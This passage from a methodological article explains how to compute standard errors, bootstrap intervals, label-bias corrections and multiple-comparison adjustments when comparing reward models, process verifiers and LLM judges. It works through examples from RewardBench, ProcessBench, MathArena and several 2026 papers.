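The second-placed model, LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, averages 82.1%. It scores 54.4% on precise instruction following, getting about 19 fewer prompts right than the leader. Those prompts account for 2.0 points of the average, which is the whole lead, as the differences on the other five parts nearly cancel. By Wang's rule of thumb, the lead has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so it falls just short of significance. A researcher with the results for each prompt could instead use the paired standard error of each part and combine the six in the same way.

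A subset's variance depends on the model's accuracy as well as the number of prompts, so the smallest subset does not always contribute most to the variance of the overall score. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original RewardBench, which has four main sections and a fifth, made of older test sets, with half the weight of each of the others. With weights *w*, the standard error of the overall score is √(Σ*w*²SE²)/Σ*w*. For the paper's top model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, this is about 0.55 points on a score of 89.0. The smallest section, Chat, has 358 prompts but contributes little of the variance, because the model gets 96.9% of them right. Chat Hard has 456 prompts, but the model gets only 76.8% of them right, and the section accounts for nearly two thirds of the variance.

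The half-weight section is itself an unweighted average of four sets with 221 to 9,000 items each, more than 17,000 in total. If a model is equally accurate on all four, the 221-item set contributes 84% of the variance in the section's score.

Setting aside prompts for development can greatly shrink the smaller parts of a benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests written guidance for language model judges, drops Ties and removes 100 prompts from each of the other five parts. That leaves 395 prompts in Focus, 83 in Math and only 60 in precise instruction following. For a judge with the accuracies in the table above, the standard error of the five-part average would rise from 1.0 to 1.6 points. Removing 500 prompts in proportion to the size of each part would have raised it only to 1.2. Averaging three runs, as *Beyond Rubrics* does, cannot make up for the lost prompts.

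### The F1 score on ProcessBench

ProcessBench scores combine two accuracies from separate groups of solutions. Let *a* be the accuracy on solutions with an error and *b* the accuracy on fully correct ones. Then

F1 = 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*)

A small change in *a* changes F1 by 2*b*²/(*a* + *b*)² times as much, and a small change in *b* by 2*a*²/(*a* + *b*)² times as much. Since the two groups are separate, their contributions to the variance add:

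SE(F1)² ≈ [2*b*²/(*a* + *b*)²]² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*n*<sub>a</sub> + [2*a*²/(*a* + *b*)²]² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*<sub>b</sub>

Suppose a verifier is right on 70% of 200 wrong solutions and 90% of 100 correct ones. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, is 2 × 0.7 × 0.9/(0.7 + 0.9), or 78.8%. Near these values, F1 changes by about 0.633 points for each point of accuracy on the wrong solutions and 0.383 points for each point on the correct ones. The two accuracies have standard errors of 3.24 and 3.00 points, so the standard error of F1 is √((0.633 × 3.24)² + (0.383 × 3.00)²), or about 2.4 points.

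The simple formula with 78.8% and 300 solutions also happens to give 2.4. But if the verifier had been right on 90% of the wrong solutions and 70% of the correct ones, F1 would still be 78.8 and its standard error would be 3.0. The error would be larger because the lower accuracy has the larger multiplier and would be measured on only 100 solutions. Readers can't distinguish the two cases from F1 alone, so papers should also report both accuracies.

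Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers for *ProcessBench*, but the groups of correct and flawed solutions are uneven because experts found mistakes in many solutions whose final answer was right. Among solutions with right final answers, 3.5% had mistakes for the easy GSM8K problems and 51.8% for OmniMath. Only 241 of the 1,000 OmniMath solutions are fully correct.

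The last column below gives the number of items a plain accuracy test would need for the same precision, if the verifier is equally accurate on both groups. This number equals 4/(1/*n*<sub>a</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>b</sub>).

| Part | Wrong solutions | Correct solutions | Equivalent plain test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 400 |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 965 |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 896 |
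| OmniMath | 759 | 241 | 732 |

On the two hardest parts, ThinkPRM leads the same model used as a judge by 14.5 and 17.9 points, and both leads remain clearly significant under this calculation. If accuracy was similar on both groups, each lead is about eight standard errors, even without pairing.

The smaller comparison in the same paper is less reliable. Khalifa and colleagues tested the effect of longer critiques on 200 OmniMath solutions, of which only about 48 would be fully correct if the subset has the same proportions as the full set. For a verifier that is right 80% of the time on both correct and incorrect solutions, misjudging one more correct solution would then lower F1 by about a point, and the standard error of its F1 is 3.3 points. ThinkPRM's 15-point lead over DiscPRM is convincing. Its 7.2-point lead over the judge is between 1.5 and 2.2 standard errors of the difference,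 depending on how much pairing reduces that error.

The headline ProcessBench figure is an unweighted average of the four F1 scores, so unequal category sizes affect it too. If accuracy is equal across categories, the 400 GSM8K solutions account for about 42% of its variance.

Verifiers that give each step a numerical score need a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. For two such models, Zheng and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the GSM8K part, and then included that part in the average. This makes the GSM8K score slightly too high, and standard errors don't include this bias. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) avoids the problem by fixing the threshold at 0.5. It reports a 4.2% lead over a strong existing PRM on the MATH part. If that means 4.2 points of F1, the lead is about two to three standard errors, before allowing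 for training noise.

### Best-of-N and the questions that can show a difference

In best-of-N, only questions with both right and wrong candidates can separate two verifiers, so the effective sample may be much smaller than the test set. Suppose a generator writes candidates for 100 questions. The candidates are all right on 60 questions, all wrong on 15, and mixed on 25. If verifier A picks a right answer on 18 of the mixed questions and verifier B on 13, they score 78% and 73%.

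Only the 25 mixed questions can show a difference between the verifiers. If A alone is right on seven of them and B alone on two, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.18. The six-question minimum for significance is 24% of the mixed questions. If the verifiers disagree on a third of these questions, about eight are discordant, and with eight the difference is significant only if the same verifier is right on all of them.

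When the verifier's scores serve as weights in a vote, as in most of the ThinkPRM experiments, even some mixed questions cannot distinguish between verifiers. If 30 of 32 candidates reach the same right answer, a verifier would have to give the other two far higher scores than the rest to change the outcome. A paper should therefore report how many questions were mixed, which takes little extra work because the researchers already have the candidates.

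A benchmark can also leave out uninformative prompts. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, sampled 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models and discarded prompts where all answers were right or all were wrong. With a few exceptions, they also dropped prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% were right. They wanted to exclude very easy prompts and lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning.

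If a quarter of ordinary questions are mixed, 100 filtered questions contain about as much information about the gap as 400 unfiltered ones. Filtering also makes the gap look larger. In the example, A leads by 20 points on the mixed questions (72% to 52%) but by only 5 points on all questions, which is the gap a user would notice.

### Noise from the candidate draw

Whether a question has both right and wrong candidates depends partly on luck. Suppose the generator solves a hard question 5% of the time. Eight candidates then have a 34% chance of including at least one right answer, so in about two-thirds of draws no verifier can pick one. With 32 candidates, the chance rises to 81%. Sampling the candidates therefore adds run noise even if the verifier is deterministic.

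Giving both verifiers the same candidates removes part of this noise from the gap between their scores, because a draw with no right answer lowers both scores equally. Malik and colleagues, for example, had 113 reward models rank the same 16 candidates per prompt. If each verifier gets its own fresh candidates, the gap includes the noise from both draws.

Averaging over many draws removes more of the noise, and a larger pool makes that cheap. Frick and colleagues define their best-of-*K* score as an average over random sets of *K* answers from the pool. For a verifier that scores each candidate separately, no simulation is necessary. Sort the pool of *M* candidates from the highest score to the lowest. The candidate in place *r* wins a random draw of *K* if the draw includes it and none of the *r* − 1 candidates above it, which has probability

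C(*M* − *r*, *K* − 1)/C(*M*, *K*)

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *m*. The expected score on the question is the sum of these probabilities over the right candidates.

When four candidates are drawn at random from a pool of eight, the candidates the verifier ranks first through fifth have chances of 50%, 29%, 14%, 6% and 1%, respectively, of being the highest-ranked in the draw. If only the second- and third-ranked answers are right, the verifier's expected score on the question is 0.43, whereas a single draw would give 0 or 1.

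The gain from averaging depends on the ratio of *M* to *K*. Using draws of *K* = 32 from a pool of *M* = 128 is at least as good as using four separate draws, so it cuts the variance from the candidate draw to a quarter or less. A pool of 32 allows only one draw of 32, so averaging does nothing. This happens at the right-hand end of Frick and colleagues' curves, where *K* reaches 32.

A larger pool of candidates does not add questions, so it does not reduce question noise. The candidates still come from the same generator, and a verifier that can pick the correct answer out from among one model's mistakes may do worse with another's. Frick and colleagues used four generators because they expected some models' answers to be harder to judge than others'.

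In beam search, two verifiers cannot share a pool of candidates, because each verifier's scores determine which partial solutions the generator extends. Random variation in the candidates therefore does not cancel out of the comparison as it would with a shared pool, and the only remedy is to run the whole search several times for each verifier.

### Items that share a prompt, passage or problem

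Ten questions about one passage contain less information than ten questions about ten passages, because a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. Let *s*<sub>*ic*</sub> be the score on item *i* of cluster *c*, and *s̄* the average over all *n* items. Then

clustered standard error = (1/*n*) × √(Σ<sub>*c*</sub> [Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*s*<sub>*ic*</sub> − *s̄*)]²)

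The clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring. If the items in a cluster are unrelated, positive and negative deviations tend to cancel, and the result is close to the usual standard error. If the deviations tend to have the same sign, the sums are large and the standard error is larger.

Suppose a model answers five questions on each of 20 passages and gets everything right on 14 passages and everything wrong on six, for a score of 70%. The deviations from this score add up to 1.5 on each of the 14 passages and −3.5 on each of the six. The squares of these totals add up to 14 × 2.25 + 6 × 12.25 = 105, so the standard error is √105/100, or 10.2 points. This equals the standard error for 20 independent questions. The simple formula with 100 questions gives 4.6 points.

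Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions per passage, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Simple SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
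| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

The ratio depends on how many items share a cluster and how similar their scores are. With *m* items per cluster and a correlation of ρ between their scores, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. MGSM's ratio of 1.88 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem.

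Reward model benchmarks also contain clusters of related items. The 984 programming items in the original RewardBench are 164 problems, each in six programming languages. If scores on versions of the same problem were as correlated as they are in MGSM, the 984 items would give only about as much information as 410 independent ones. For one measure, Frick and colleagues draw five pairs of answers from each prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer, so pairs from the same prompt may even share an answer.

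For comparing two systems, the same formula applies to the differences between their scores on each item. The correction may be smaller for these differences because shared difficulty cancels. The correction is unreliable with only a few clusters, since each one then has a large influence on the estimate.

### One bootstrap for all four cases

Miller allows the bootstrap for complicated scores and sampling schemes, and these four cases qualify. A single recipe covers category averages, F1, best-of-N and clusters:

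1. Choose the unit to resample. This is the largest thing that items share: the question, or the passage or source problem if several questions come from it.
2. Keep everything that belongs to a unit together, including both systems' results, all candidates and all repeated runs.
3. Within each category, draw as many units as the category has, allowing repeats. For an F1 score, draw the wrong and the correct solutions separately. If one source problem has solutions of both kinds, draw whole problems instead and let the counts vary.
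4. Recalculate both systems' final scores from the drawn units, with the benchmark's own weights, and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval, and their standard deviation is the standard error.

Resampling only the questions already captures the noise from sampling candidates, because each question's result depends on the candidates drawn for it. Redrawing the candidates within each resampled question as well would count that noise twice. Resampling questions does not capture training noise, because every resample uses the same trained verifiers.

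The recipe has the bootstrap's weakness on small samples, and the relevant sample size is the number of units in the subsets that contribute most of the variance. In *Beyond Rubrics*, that would be the 60 instruction-following prompts, however many prompts the other subsets have.

For category averages, adding the variances by formula avoids some of this, because each small category can have its own, better estimate. For F1, researchers can draw *a* and *b* from their Beta posteriors and calculate F1 from each pair. Arawjo's evalstats package does not yet handle F1 or stratified designs, so researchers have to write these calculations themselves.

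### Labels written by a model

All of these methods treat the labels as correct. For the Factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had two language models separately judge whether each answer was accurate. They kept only the answers on which the models agreed, and spot-checked examples by hand. The agreement rule removes many random errors, but not mistakes that both models tend to make.

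Human labels are not perfect either. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues required three experts to agree on the first wrong step, and added up to two more when the first three disagreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed. Among the OmniMath solutions with errors that they kept, the first three experts had agreed on only 47.8%. The benchmark therefore measures performance on solutions that experts could agree on, which are probably easier than average.

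Random label errors make gaps between systems look smaller. If a share *e* of correct/incorrect labels is flipped at random, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, so with 5% errors a 5-point gap looks like 4.5 points. Errors that favor one system are worse because they can create a gap where none exists.

When a language model judge supplies the labels and is biased toward one system, a larger test set makes a false significant difference more likely. Suppose two systems both truly succeed 70% of the time, but the judge approves one system's answers 3 percentage points more often because they are longer. Using Wang's rule for the standard error, a paired test would find a significant difference about 10% of the time with 100 questions, 54% of the time with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000.

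Researchers often defend such labels by showing that the judge agrees well with people on a sample. Arawjo simulated this practice and found that high agreement does not protect against false positives. For ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range labelled "almost perfect" in common guidelines. The rate returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For right-or-wrong labels, the rate fell as agreement rose, but it was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. A likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias toward one system can produce a statistically significant difference.

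Arawjo also gives an example in which six language models from different providers graded 860 real student essays on four topics. Their average grades agreed with those of trained human raters at a kappa of 0.66. A test on the models' grades found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human grades for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

The correction is called prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It takes the judge's average over all items and adjusts it by the judge's average error on a random sample that people have also labeled:

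corrected average = judge's average on all items + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample

Suppose a judge approves 740 of 1,000 answers. People label a random 100 of them and approve 68, while the judge approved 73 of the same 100. The judge's approval rate therefore appears to be about 5 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 74 − 5 = 69%. This bias can occur even with 91% agreement on the sample, if the judge approved seven answers that people rejected and rejected two that people approved.

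| Estimate | Approved | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 answers | 74% | 1.4 |
| People alone, 100 answers | 68% | 4.7 |
| Corrected | 69% | 3.2 |

The corrected standard error is larger than the judge's own because it includes the uncertainty about the judge's bias, so subtracting 5 points and keeping the 1.4 would be a mistake. The corrected standard error is still smaller than the one from the human labels alone because the judge's verdicts on the other 900 answers add information. Evalstats uses a refined version of this correction that gives a poor judge less weight.

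How much the judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its labels and the human ones. With *n* human labels among *N* items, the corrected estimate is about as precise as

*n*/(1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

human labels alone. In the example ρ² is 0.62, so the 100 labels do the work of about 228. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and giving up on the judge below 0.2. With 30 human labels, 300 items and a ρ² of 0.4, the judge adds the equivalent of only 17 labels.

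In the essay example, the correction used 30 human-labeled essays per topic and gave a p-value of 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples, and the corrected test found a difference in 5.0% of them. The correction can also reveal a real effect. In a simulated case, a judge that preferred long answers rated a plainer writing style 0.08 points worse on a 25-point scale. After correction, the plainer style was estimated to be 1.43 points better, close to the true improvement of 1.5.

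The sample must be random, and the researchers must not have used it to improve the judge's instructions. To compare two systems on the same questions, people have to label both systems' answers to each sampled question. Arawjo advises at least 30 labels per system, and evalstats does not calculate a correction with fewer than 15. If the judge happens to match all the human labels in a small sample, the method wrongly estimates the judge's error rate as zero. In that case, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items per system, one for each direction of error.

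Benchmark makers could use the same method to check labels like those in the Factuality part, by having people relabel a random sample. This check would not recover the answers they discarded when the two language models disagreed.

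## Ranking many systems and reporting the best one

A table of ten systems contains 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs. If all ten systems are equally good and a researcher runs a paired test at the 5% level on every pair, at least one pair will differ significantly about 63% of the time. The figure would be 90% if the 45 tests were independent, but they aren't, because each system appears in nine of them. The top score is also likely to be too high, because a system is more likely to come first on a test where it was lucky.

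### How much of the top score is luck

Suppose ten verifiers each have a true accuracy of 80% and answer the same 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 4 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best verifier should lead the average by about 6 points. In general,

expected lead = *a* × SE × √(1 − ρ)

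where *a* depends on the number of systems and ρ is the correlation between their scores. Correlation reduces the lead because, as in a paired test, shared question difficulty cancels out. A correlation of 0.5, which Wang's rule of thumb implies for typical pairs of models, gives a lead of about 4 points.

| Equally good systems | *a* | Lead if independent | Lead if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
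| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 | 7.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the best and worst of the ten verifiers would typically be almost 9 points apart. Reducing the winner's expected lead to 1 point would take about 1,900 questions.

Ten equal systems are the extreme case. A system that is truly far ahead will come first without luck, and its score will have little of this bias. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the bias from the results themselves with a modified bootstrap:

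1. From a test of *N* tasks, draw a smaller number *m* at random, allowing repeats. They use *m* = *N*<sup>0.9</sup>, or 268 tasks out of 500.
2. Rank all the systems on the drawn tasks, and note how far the winner's score there exceeds its own score on the full test.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess.
4. Multiply by √(*m*/*N*), because a smaller sample is noisier than the full test, and subtract the result from the top score.

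The ordinary bootstrap, which draws *N* tasks with replacement, works badly here because it treats small gaps between nearly equal systems as real. Drawing fewer than *N* tasks in each resample makes those gaps small compared with the noise.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. For the leaders on SWE-bench Verified, the correction was 0.9 points.

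### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Three common procedures adjust the significance threshold for the number of tests, *m*.

Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests, *m*, and counts a result as significant only if its p-value is at or below 0.05/*m*. This keeps the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive, at or below 5%. Each test has at most a 0.05/*m* chance of a false positive, and the probability of at least one can't exceed the sum of those chances, however the tests are related.

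Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never accepts fewer results:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That result and all later ones are not significant.

To see why the guarantee holds, suppose *m*₀ of the comparisons have no real difference. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least *m*₀ tests remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/*m*₀. The chance that any of the *m*₀ p-values is at or below 0.05/*m*₀ is at most 5%.

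The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the results it accepts:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *i*-th with 0.05 × *i*/*m*.
3. Find the last one at or below its threshold, and accept it and every smaller one, even if some of those missed their own thresholds.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it allows a few false positives among many real findings. The proof that it controls the false discovery rate covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, but the pairwise comparisons in a results table may not meet either condition. For example, a lucky score for system B makes A look worse against B and B look better against C.

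### A result that just misses the threshold

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested ways to reduce bias in language models that judge pairs of answers. Five models judged the same 400 pairs from MT-Bench, first with a plain prompt and then with various fixes, and were scored on agreement with the benchmark's human preference labels. One fix, the position swap, runs the judge twice with the answers in opposite orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ.

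The first version of the paper reports seven McNemar tests. "Gained" counts the items that only the fixed judge got right, and "lost" those that only the plain judge got right. The last three columns give the threshold under each method.

| Judge and fix | Gained / lost | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, combined | 67 / 22 | < 0.0001 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
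| Claude Sonnet 4, step-by-step reasoning | 62 / 33 | 0.004 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 | 0.0143 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, position swap | 32 / 14 | 0.012 | 0.0071 | 0.0100 | 0.0214 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, combined | 41 / 26 | 0.087 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.0286 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, position swap | 29 / 19 | 0.194 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 | 0.0357 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, combined | 29 / 20 | 0.253 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 | 0.0429 |
| GPT-4o, combined | 39 / 29 | 0.275 | 0.0071 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

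Only the two Claude results are significant under Bonferroni or Holm correction. The 4.6-point gain from the position swap for Gemini Pro would also be significant under Benjamini-Hochberg. Soumik chose Holm and acknowledges that this result fails, but calls it "marginally significant" and still recommends the position swap for that model. That label has no defined error rate. A Holm-adjusted p-value, here 5 × 0.012 = 0.06, would have shown readers how close the result was to passing.

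The choice of test and the number of tests counted matter as much as the correction. The mid-p version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.008 for the same counts, which passes Holm's threshold. But seven tests is probably an undercount, because Soumik mostly tested the best fix for each model, picked from a table of 20 combinations of model and fix. With 20 tests, Holm's second and third thresholds are 0.0026 and 0.0028, so the second Claude result would fail as well.

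A revised version of the paper reports new counts for the Gemini Pro comparison, with 19 gained and 16 lost (p = 0.735), but its text still describes the old result as marginally significant. The result for the combined fix on Gemini Flash became stronger, rising from a gain of 1.2 points in the first version to 7.5 in the second (p = 0.0003). Chance may not be the only cause of these changes, because some model names in the study can point to different versions over time.

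### Correcting all 45 comparisons

Comparing every pair of ten systems takes 45 tests, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0011. To reach that threshold on an exact McNemar test, one system must answer at least eleven more questions correctly than the other, up from six for a single comparison. Eleven questions is 11 percentage points on a 100-question test and 37 points on one year of AIME, which has 30 questions.

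Arawjo considers Bonferroni too conservative when the systems share questions and, based on simulations, recommends two alternatives for small tests. Shaffer's method improves on Holm's by using the fact that one difference implies others. If two of ten systems differ, none of the other eight can be equal to both, so at most 36 of the 45 pairs can be truly equal. Both methods start by dividing the significance level by 45, but after the first significant result Shaffer's divides it by 36 and Holm's by 44. The Romano-Wolf method resamples the data to estimate how large the biggest difference would be by chance, which accounts for correlations between the comparisons. Arawjo recommends it only for tests with 30 or more questions.

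The gain over Bonferroni may be modest for a typical table. If all ten systems' scores are equally correlated, the correct threshold for the largest gap is 3.16 standard errors, compared with 3.26 under Bonferroni. Shared question difficulty does not make Bonferroni much more conservative because it cancels out of the paired differences.

### Intervals for ranks and groups of tied systems

A rank interval gives the range of places a system could plausibly hold. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from new mathematics competitions, calculates it by comparing each model with every other in a paired permutation test. If 3 of 20 models are significantly better than a given model and 10 are significantly worse, its interval runs from 4th to 10th place. The formula printed in the paper swaps the two counts, so a model that beat all the others would come last.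 The published tables rank the models in the right order, so the mistake seems to be only in the text.

The calculation has two more serious weaknesses. Each model answers every problem four times, but the test as described swaps single answers between models rather than whole problems. The accuracy intervals also treat repeated answers as new questions, which makes them too narrow for a claim about similar problems. On the 30 problems of BRUMO, a competition at Brown University, OpenAI's o3 scored 95.8%, plus or minus 3.6 points. The usual formula gives that margin for 120 independent questions, but for 30 questions it gives 7.2 points.

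MathArena gives o3 a rank interval of 1 to 1 on BRUMO, where it led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 7 answers out of 120. A test that grouped the answers by problem could find that lead significant only if the two models' averages differed on at least six of the 30 problems.

Balunović and colleagues also describe no correction for multiple comparisons. Among ten equally good systems, uncorrected paired tests at the 0.05 threshold would wrongly separate any given system from at least one other about 27% of the time, so its nominal 95% rank interval would be too narrow. Using a threshold of 0.05/9 in that system's nine tests corrects its interval, and using 0.05/45 in all 45 pairwise tests corrects the intervals for all ten systems at once.

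Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, has a simpler rule. It counts one model as better than another only if their confidence intervals do not overlap. For two independent scores with equally wide intervals, this is equivalent to a test at the 0.0056 level, which is Bonferroni's threshold for nine comparisons. However, the rule doesn't become stricter as more models are added. On a benchmark where all systems answer the same questions, it would also lose the advantage of pairing.

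Xu and colleagues compute rank intervals from the same resamples they use to correct the top score. They count how often each system gets each rank and report the range that holds the middle 80% of its ranks, which is narrower than a 95% interval would be.

Grouping tied systems is difficult because statistical ties are not transitive. Suppose A, B and C score 85%, 80% and 75%, and a gap must reach 7 points to be significant. A is tied with B, and B with C, but A is significantly better than C. Xu and colleagues go down the table and add systems to a group as long as all their rank intervals share at least one rank. The boundaries depend partly on where the first group starts, so two adjacent systems in different groups may not differ significantly.

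### Choices made after seeing the scores

All of these methods require knowing which systems were compared. Papers often report one version of a verifier after its developers tried many and chose the checkpoint, prompt, value of *N* in best-of-N or subset of questions that gave the best score. Five checkpoints, three prompts and four values of *N* make 60 variants. If all of them are truly 80% accurate and their scores correlate at 0.8, the best will score about 4 points too high on 100 questions. Choosing subsets has a similar effect. If developers compare a new verifier with an equally good older one on ten separate subsets, the new one will appear significantly better on at least one of them up to 22% of the time.

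*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites a documented case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a voting platform and released the best. Yang and Chen explain that readers cannot correct for such a search because the number of variants and the correlation between their scores are usually secret.

Even researchers with access to the variants can get the correlation wrong. In one family of five related models, Yang and Chen measured a correlation of 0.90 across all individual questions but only 0.46 for the average score that a leaderboard would use, because a small benchmark contributed most of that average's variance. Resampling whole subjects in the larger benchmark, instead of single questions, raised the second correlation to 0.92. For 27 equally good variants on the 100-question test, the expected bias in the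 best score would be 5.9 points at a correlation of 0.46 and 2.3 points at 0.92.

Their alternative is a curve that gives, for each assumed correlation, the largest number of hidden variants at which a published lead would still be significant. On one such curve, the lead remains significant with up to 17 variants if the correlation is at least 0.56. The curve shows how much hidden selection a claim could withstand, but not how much took place. The guarantee also doesn't cover variants that developers created in response to earlier scores on the benchmark, and much tuning is done this way.

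A held-out set avoids the bias that comes from reporting the best of many systems. Researchers make every choice on one set of questions, then test the chosen version once on questions that played no part in the choice. Luck on the first set does not carry over to the second, so the new score is unbiased however many variants they tried. For example, a team that tunes on 100 MATH-500 problems could report its result on the other 400.

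A held-out set no longer gives an unbiased score if the researchers dislike the result, change the verifier and test it on the same questions again. Even if they test only once, the score is unbiased only for the chosen checkpoint. If they picked the best of several training seeds, the method's typical checkpoint may be worse.

### The case against correcting

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to detect. In the earlier example, a paired test needed about 400 questions to detect a 5-point gap with 80% power. With Bonferroni's threshold for 45 pairs, the power on those 400 questions falls to about 32%, and restoring it to 80% takes about 860 questions. Few test sets in this field are that large, so strict correction could leave most tables with no significant results.

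Critics also object that the choice of which tests to count together is arbitrary. The significance threshold for Soumik's position swap is 0.010 with seven tests and 0.0028 with 20, though the 46 discordant items are the same. A researcher could avoid the correction by publishing each comparison in a separate paper.

The objection about power is a good reason to avoid unnecessary tests, but not to ignore tests already run. A paper comparing one new verifier with nine baselines needs nine comparisons rather than all 45 pairwise ones. If it claims only that the verifier beats all nine baselines, it needs no correction, provided that each test is significant at the 5% level. If that claim is false, at least one baseline is as good as the verifier, and the test against that baseline has at most a 5% chance of a false positive. A claim that the verifier beats at least one of the nine does need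 correction.

Researchers can decide less arbitrarily which tests belong together by asking which results they could have reported as the main finding. If they would have recommended any of the 20 combinations of judge and fix had it scored well, all 20 belong together. Researchers can settle this by naming the main comparison before they run the test. They can then report the other comparisons with ordinary intervals, say how many there were, and treat the promising ones as candidates to retest on new questions.

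## Common mistaken arguments that a small gap is robust

Many papers defend a small lead without a significance test, citing instead a result that held when part of the experiment was repeated, such as a lead that appeared with every seed or on every benchmark. The value of a repetition depends on what changed. Repeating the experiment on the same questions gives no evidence about other questions, and repeating it with the same trained model gives no evidence about retraining.

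### The subset resembles the full set

In *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models to predict how likely an unfinished solution is to end in a right answer. Each training label came from eight attempts to complete the solution, so it was noisy and could take only nine values. They had the model predict a probability for each of the nine values instead of a single number, and reported gains of about 1 to 2 points. They tested on MATH-500 and wrote that "the subset evaluation produces similar results to the full-set evaluation", citing the paper that introduced Math-Shepherd, an earlier verifier.

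This is a reasonable point, because MATH-500 is a random sample of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set and so favors no verifier on average. The sample also contains a tenth of the full set, which makes it slightly more precise than the usual formula implies. For a subset of *n* questions from a full set of *N*,

standard error = usual standard error × √(1 − *n*/*N*)

At a score of 30%, typical of the best-of-N results in this paper, the standard error is 2.05 × √0.9, or 1.9 points, so about 95% of random subsets would give a score within 3.8 points of the full-set score. That is close enough for many purposes, but the error is larger than the gain the subset is used to detect.

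Pairing the results by question makes the estimated gap between two verifiers more precise, but a small lead can still reverse on a subset. Suppose two verifiers disagree on 13% of the questions and one leads by 1 point on the full set. The leader would fall behind on about a quarter of random 500-question subsets. If the two disagreed on only 5% of the questions, it would fall behind on about one subset in seven.

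Large gaps do carry over from a subset to the full set. In one comparison by Sun and colleagues, beam search solved 43.6% of the problems with a verifier trained on every step and 17.0% with one trained only on final answers. No random subset of this size would plausibly reverse that result.

### A small spread between seeds

The small spread between runs in *VANTAGE-Bench* is a poor basis for comparing models because it leaves out question noise. On a task that asks models to verify events in 163 video items, one model's scores across three seeds at temperature 0 had a standard deviation of 0.31 points. The 95% interval for question noise, for the same model and task, was ±7.6 points. An error bar based on the seeds alone would be about ±0.6 points, too narrow by a factor of 12.

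A seed can also control which questions the models get, and then the spread across seeds includes question noise. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) built a program that writes test conversations about defeasible reasoning, in which a model must draw a conclusion and withdraw it if later facts defeat it. They ran the program with 20 seeds, each producing 30 new conversations of each of two kinds. Each of the eight models' accuracy had a standard deviation of between 2.4 and 5.4 points across the 20 sets.

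Those figures are a good measure of noise on 30 conversations. But the paper relies mainly on another statistic, an intraclass correlation of 0.949, and concludes that its scores "reflect stable model properties rather than sampling variability". The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between the things measured:

intraclass correlation = (variance between systems) / (variance between systems + noise variance)

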